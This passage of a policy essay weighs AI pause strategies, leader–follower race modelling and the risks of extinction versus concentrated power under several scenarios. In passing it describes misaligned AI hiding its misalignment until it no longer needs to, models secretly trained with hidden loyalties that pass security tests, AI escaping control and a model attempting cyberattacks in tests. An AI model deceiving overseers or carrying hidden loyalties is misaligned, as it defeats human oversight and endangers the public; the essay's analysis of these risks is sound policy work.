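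The risk ceiling and the older-models rule do badly because they slow the leader late in the race, when its models are already very capable. The follower catches up, leaving the world with two sets of highly dangerous models for longer. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole race, so less of it comes at the most dangerous stage. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preference for late delay, at least while China keeps racing.

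What companies do with the freed compute matters even more. Moving research compute to safety lowers the world's risk to 29 percent, while using it all to serve customers leaves the risk at 71 percent. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. That rule is easy to check, but in this scenario it gives up most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project would like to include safety research in a pause if possible, and these numbers strongly support doing so.

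The leader also causes most of the danger in a full-speed race. If its success ends the danger, the leader accounts for 67 of the 80 points and the follower for 13. The follower is less careful, but it usually doesn't reach the most dangerous stage before the leader finishes. Someone who fears extinction should worry at least as much about how the leader behaves as about the follower winning.

### What happens after one country finishes

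The risk is much higher in the last column of the table because the follower goes on to develop equally capable AI. The difference is even larger when both countries pause. After a 24-month mutual pause, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, and 79 percent if the follower continues.

The follower's weaker safety research explains most of this. In the scenario, a leader that moves its research compute to safety for two years cuts the danger from its later models to about 1 percent of what it would have been. The follower, learning at half the leader's normal rate, cuts its own to only 36 percent. Most of the follower's risk would come at a later stage, which it never reaches if the leader finishes first and ends the danger. If the follower carries on, the world faces that risk as well as the leader's.

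The length of the race also affects the risk. If it would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 26 percent risk, even if the first country to finish ends the danger.

How the leader would end the danger is much less clear. Gan suggests a "defensive intervention" as an example but does not derive it from the model. The leader would have to keep control of its AI and use it to stop the follower or make the follower's AI safe. Stopping another country's programme would also take the kind of power that worries people who fear lasting domination.

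In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz gives reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would provide this much control. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents, and its advantage over China is much smaller. AI might also be dangerous enough to escape human control without being reliable enough to let one country direct another. Mateusz warns that a country unsure of winning might attack its rival first, a danger that Gan's percentages don't include.

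Helping the follower with safety would require less power. If the leader pauses for 12 months and the follower later finishes its own race, the risk is 94 percent. It falls to 62 percent if the follower's safety knowledge grows at the leader's normal rate, and to 47 percent if the follower's own safety research stays at half that rate but it adopts half of the leader's safety advances. These risks are still terrible, but the reduction is a reason an extinction-focused leader might want to give its safety methods to a rival while keeping its capability methods secret.

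### Does a careful developer's lead buy safety?

Many people who fear extinction think there can be no good winner. Mateusz quotes an argument that the contest between the West and China is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. If nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI, an American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one. Bauschard raises a similar problem for Amodei, asking why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and every other source of national strength.

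The reply is that developers differ in how careful they are, and a careful one with a lead has time to slow down. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He argues that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In Gan's scenario, a lead helps if the leader uses it to pause for safety research. A 12-month pause lowers the world's risk from 80 to 29 percent if the leader's success then ends the danger. A leader that keeps racing gets no such benefit, however careful it intends to be later.

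The reply also holds only if a year is long enough to align superintelligent AI. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough and that the work would probably take more than a year. A misaligned system that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on finding and fixing faults one at a time. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carried out Plan A.

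Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his view that people working on alignment with AI's help "are likely to converge on wrong answers". Soares would prefer to shut down superintelligence development, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to do so. If he is right, a one-year lead is worth little to anybody, and a pause helps mainly by making a longer, worldwide halt possible.

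It is also hard to say who the careful developer is. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, but only after its own models had behaved dangerously. Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August but delayed its next model in November. Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests, which is a bad sign for Moonshot, but the Chinese government has a strong interest in preventing AI from escaping its control. None of this justifies Gan's assumption that the follower learns half as much about safety. A leader that felt threatened might also stop being careful.

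### If open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models could bring many more developers close to the level at which AI could kill everyone. How much this matters depends on where a pause stops the frontier. If it stops well below that level, open-weight developers can catch up without adding much to the risk of extinction. But if it stops just short of that level and they can continue, the number of groups able to cross it could rise quickly. Ten groups that each had a 10 percent risk of causing extinction would be far more dangerous than three, even if none was unusually reckless.

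The cost of hardware would keep that number down at first. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so in Gan's terms a worldwide pause would stop the danger from training new models but not the danger from using published ones. The public could still reduce that remaining danger through better defences, but governments could not end it by ordering a few companies to stop.

Openness could also make developers hurry less. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the best common speed limit. Plan A's requirement to publish research works partly this way. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Foreign rivals could also read whatever the companies published.

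Moonshot's release of K3 is a poor test of Gan's result, because Moonshot published its weights and methods while Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs secret. When only one company publishes, its competitors can copy its work and still have a chance to get ahead.

The other danger is that people could use open-weight models to kill on a large scale. Amodei lists AI-assisted bioterrorism among the serious risks. Kokotajlo ranks misuse by weak actors last among five major problems and considers it mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have an advantage over defenders. His ranking covers misuse in general, but published weights make biological misuse harder to manage because users can remove the safeguards.

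An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. If catastrophe means only extinction, misuse counts for much less than loss of control, unless a weapon could reach nearly everyone or leave too few survivors for humanity to recover.

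## How each outcome counts when catastrophe means concentrated power

If catastrophe means concentrated power, a coup counts as one when nobody can later remove the people who took power, whereas someone who fears only extinction can regard it as a disaster that humanity survives. Having few AI developers may make the world easier to keep safe, but it also leaves fewer obstacles for anyone who wants to rule it.

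### How AI could help a small group take control

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire and officials to carry out orders, and any of these people can refuse or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies.

A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be personally loyal, so that military robots running on them would pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until the group was powerful enough to take over.

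Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to cooperate, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot. The plot would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, it would stay secret nine times in ten. Real plotters choose their helpers carefully, so the difference would be smaller, but every job that AI takes over still removes a person who could have refused to help.

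Pausing AI at today's level would leave most of this protection in place, because current models can do much of a programmer's job but cannot replace an army or a police force. A pause at a higher level might preserve less of it. In Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, early in a five-year pause at the level of top human experts, and governments can keep replacing people with the models they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, warned in his 80,000 Hours interview that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Plan A would pay every citizen a dividend from AI's growth, partly to preserve some of their economic power.

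### If today's leaders stay ahead

A joint pause can prevent concentration of power if the alternative is a secret race, by stopping every developer before any of them has superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo expects that only a few companies would have it for a time in such a race. They might be able to destroy their competitors, and would have a pressing reason to do so before those competitors caught up. If all of these companies were in one country, its government would have the same opportunity against other countries.

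In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander describes a quieter way to win. A company could come to dominate AI as Google dominated search, but it would collect everything the world now pays in wages. Ordinary people would have little say, whether the company and its government shared the gains or fought over them. A pause would give legislatures time to write rules while they still had the power to enforce them.

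This argument gets weaker the longer a pause protects the same companies from competition. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied nearly all advanced AI for ten years while nobody else could train a competing model. Kokotajlo worries that when so few companies provide AI, subtle, undetected biases in their chatbots could swing elections. Customers who suspected a bias would have few other providers to switch to.

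A government would also find three companies easier to control than 30. Kokotajlo gives the example of a president who secretly orders that AI systems be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. With three suppliers, he would need only a handful of executives to agree. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government can act, and a president with worse motives could use similar powers.

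The type of pause matters as much as its length. A ban on all large training runs would preserve the three companies' dominance for much longer than a ceiling that others could reach. A ban only on releasing models would be worse than either, because it would give developers the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

A short pause at today's level of capability therefore probably lowers the risk of concentration, as long as the pause covers the models that companies use internally. A pause of ten years or more could easily raise that risk unless new companies can reach the frontier.

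### If a rival state catches up

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for everybody. Authoritarian governments have so far needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, which has limited how much they could repress. Advanced AI might remove that limit. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. It also says China's exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

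In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American AI is one to two years ahead of China's. Other countries prefer to work with the United States, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but the Chinese government puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries, giving Beijing influence over those markets. If only the United States paused, China could therefore gain a great deal of power well before its models became the best.

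Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that neither country can win in this way. The two law professors quote Vice President JD Vance's fear that, if America paused for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and reply that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1. They argue that to win permanently, one country would have to conquer the other, threaten it with annihilation, or destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watching it. They think American politicians who want that kind of victory should tell voters so.

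Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line but disagrees about how long an advantage can last and how much it is worth. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because factories and manufacturing skill are much harder to copy than software. AI depends on both software and chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Arbel and Tokson are probably right that a lead in models won't last, but a lead in computing power could last much longer, and a country with far more computing power can run far more AI workers.

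The other possible exception is AI that improves itself. If each improvement made the next one easier, a small lead could quickly become decisive. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, which would give a follower time to start improving its own AI the same way. Nobody has tested this, and a reader who disagrees has a much stronger reason to fear a pause that lets a rival reach self-improving AI first.

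### Would Chinese dominance be much worse than American dominance?

Anthropic's preferred scenario also concentrates power, because a small number of companies, all of them American, hold the frontier. Anthropic defends it on the grounds that elected governments would oversee those companies. Kokotajlo uses this appeal to democracy to argue for restraint, saying that anyone who wants the United States to beat China because the US is a democracy should also make sure it stays one. He imagines a president and a chief executive struggling for command of superintelligent AI, with the winner able to become dictator of America.

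China's Communist Party already rules without competitive elections or independent courts, so advanced AI could make its rule permanent without a coup. An American president or executive would first have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and the armed forces. This is a good reason to expect a Chinese monopoly on advanced AI to be worse, but the difference shrinks if AI makes a coup easy. People who reach the top in either country tend to want power, and a history of elections does not guarantee that they will continue once a leader has an obedient AI army.

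Someone in India or Brazil has less reason to prefer one monopoly over the other, because they can't vote in either country. Some people who doubt that a Chinese win would be much worse also argue that the Party's determination to stay in power makes it more likely to stop a dangerous AI. That argument matters more for the risk of extinction than for concentrated power, because the same determination would make the Party's rule last.

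A rival that catches up does not necessarily dominate anyone. In Gan's main example, China draws level with a halted United States and a year later is only about two and a half months ahead. That could leave neither government able to dictate terms to the other or to the rest of the world. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that hackers could attack, so even a large lead in AI might not let the United States disarm China.

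Such a balance would protect states from each other but do little to protect their citizens. A Chinese government with AI equal to America's could automate repression at home without defeating another country, and an American president could misuse AI whether the country's foreign rival was strong or weak. Fear of falling behind might even give both governments a reason to demand emergency powers. It could also lead one of them to attack before the other gained a decisive weapon. For someone who fears one ruler over everyone, a balance is still better than a monopoly, but it allows for two permanent dictatorships.

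### If open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models make it hard for any company or government to decide who may use AI. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* says they help prevent concentrated power but also require strong defences against misuse. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares them with strong encryption. Few people run a model on their own hardware, but a medium-sized company can, and privacy services can offer the same model to others. Anyone who starts to fear surveillance can switch to one of these services, and if enough ordinary people use them, a government can't treat every user as a suspect.

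Publishing a model gives people the model but not the hardware to run it. If every country had the same open-weight model and ran it on the same share of its compute, the US would have ten AI workers for every one in China and nearly seven for every one in the rest of the world, given the division of compute at the start of Plan A. A few companies own most of the American chips, so they would still control most of the AI workers, and a government with a million chips would still be far more powerful than an opposition movement with one rack.

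Repressive governments can also download open models such as Kimi K3, and their secret police can probably afford to run more copies than the dissidents they are looking for. A developer could also hide a loyalty in a model before publishing it. Outsiders could test the weights for as long as they liked, but they would find the loyalty more easily if they could also see how the developer trained the model.

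Plan A would ban new open-weight models and try to get most of the benefit of openness from published research and a wider spread of chips. According to Alexander, Plan A predicts about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. If the leader is one of the ten, it would have at most 31 percent of the group's compute. Spreading compute this widely would do more than open weights alone to stop one company from dominating.

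It would not stop the companies from cooperating. Kokotajlo admits that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could together run the world as an oligarchy. Published research is supposed to make that harder by exposing hidden loyalties and biases. If researchers found that Claude favoured Anthropic, for example, the public could examine its training and judge whether the company had done it deliberately.

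Alexander is less confident than Plan A is. He points out that a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open-weight models and leave out the duty to publish research. Everyone else would then lose the models they can run independently and get nothing in return. This is a good reason to link the ban and the duty to publish so that neither takes effect without the other.

### Does enforcing a pause create the power it is meant to prevent?

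Someone has to check that developers have stopped during a pause, and critics of Plan A have called its rules a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the plan's registration, inspections and off switches would apply to AI chipmakers, their customers and data centres.

He compares these rules with the way the United States regulates medicines such as Xanax. The government inspects the factories and pharmacies, and most other people hardly notice. He estimates that AI chipmaking would go from being about as regulated as the average industry to being more strictly regulated than about 95 percent of industries. The Trump administration already introduced several such controls in January 2026, including a requirement that some chipmakers check who their customers are.

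People would not need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might tax the chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI.

Alexander's comparison works well for surveillance of ordinary people, but less well for the power to switch off chips. An inspector who closes a Xanax factory causes a shortage of one medicine. If AI did most of the world's work, two governments able to halt the data centres could stop almost any economy. Each might restrain the other, but a third country would depend on both.

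An indefinite pause would need increasingly intrusive enforcement as training came to require less compute. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold each year, then after ten years a single H100 chip could do in about 20 days what takes 100,000 of them 12 days now. Governments would then have to monitor small offices and homes, or stop researchers from discovering and sharing better methods. They would also have to deal with any country that refused to comply, since it might become enormously rich by breaking the ban. Critics of a long pause conclude that it would eventually take something close to a world police state, whose habits of secrecy and distrust could outlast the pause.

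Governments might well give up the pause rather than accept such a system. That makes tyranny less likely, but the pause would fail. A pause of a few years avoids most of the problem, because inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and leave everyone else alone.

A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more generally that for every plan that prevents concentration of power, there is a similar plan that gives the power to the people carrying it out, and they have every reason to choose that one. For example, Plan A calls for AI companies to delete customers' conversations, but governments could keep the inspections and quietly drop that rule.

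Kokotajlo replies that the same is true of every other plan, and that the opportunities for surveillance would be worse with fewer companies, fewer countries and less public knowledge of how AI is trained. He thinks only a complete shutdown could plausibly be less worrying. He told 80,000 Hours that Plan A might not make power less concentrated than it is today, only less concentrated than it would be under the alternatives. He also said public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

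The plan therefore includes further protections, such as honest AI advisers for voters and limits on AI that is extremely good at persuasion. It also proposes a new way for the police to search private data. An AI agent would examine the data where it is stored, answer one question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist, and then delete itself. Kokotajlo argues that this would restrict what governments do with data they already collect, though he accepts that they might use it to justify collecting more. How well the restriction works depends on which questions are permitted, because a government that may ask whether someone is a terrorist might later ask whether they support the opposition.

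Plan A also predicts reliable lie detectors by the mid-2030s. Voters could demand that politicians use them, or rulers could use them to find disloyal officials. Kokotajlo would not ban the detectors, because a secret military project might then build the only ones. The plan therefore depends heavily on how strong democratic institutions are when the technology arrives.

### How the ranking can change

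The three outcomes compare as follows under the two definitions:

| Outcome | If catastrophe means extinction | If catastrophe includes concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Today's leaders stay ahead | Fewer developers can cause a disaster, and governments can inspect them more easily | Nobody can race far ahead, but a few companies or one government may entrench themselves |
| A rival state catches up | Another developer reaches dangerous capabilities, perhaps with less care | The two states may balance each other, but each can tighten its control at home, and an authoritarian state may pull ahead |
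| Open-weight models catch up | Many groups get close to dangerous capabilities, and nobody can withdraw the models | Nobody can cut others off from AI, but the owners of most of the compute still have most of the power |

An example with invented numbers shows how the definition can decide which outcome is best. The second column gives the chance that humanity survives but a small group gains lasting control:

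| Outcome | Extinction | Lasting concentration of power | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's leaders stay ahead | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| A rival state catches up | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| Open-weight models catch up | 25% | 10% | 35% |

Someone who counts only extinction prefers the frozen lead, at 10 percent. Someone who counts both catastrophes prefers open-weight models, at 35 percent.

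The frozen lead would stay in first place if its concentration risk were less than 15 points above that of open models and less than 10 points above that of a rival's advance. For the whole order to stay the same, the rival's concentration risk would also have to be less than 5 points above that of open models. Concentration risks of 20 percent for the frozen lead, 14 for the rival's advance and 10 for open models would meet these conditions, with totals of 30, 34 and 35 percent. A short pause that let new companies reach the frontier might lower the frozen lead's concentration risk to 20 percent. Unequal compute could also restore the frozen lead to first place by raising the concentration risk of open models. An increase from 10 to 20 percent would bring their total to 45 percent, compared with 40 for the frozen lead.

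The totals give extinction and concentrated power equal weight. Many people would give concentrated power less, because people can recover from some dictatorships but never from extinction. In the example, the frozen lead is best for anyone who considers lasting concentration of power less than three-quarters as bad as extinction. The full ranking stays the same for anyone who considers it less than a third as bad.

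The two risks may also be harder to separate than they appear in the table. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it with a great deal of power, which makes it easier for a misaligned system to take over. If a third of the cases in the concentration column ended in extinction for this reason, the extinction risks would rise to 20, 28 and 28 percent, while the totals would stay the same. The frozen lead would still have the lowest extinction risk, but its advantage over open models would fall from 15 percentage points to about 8.
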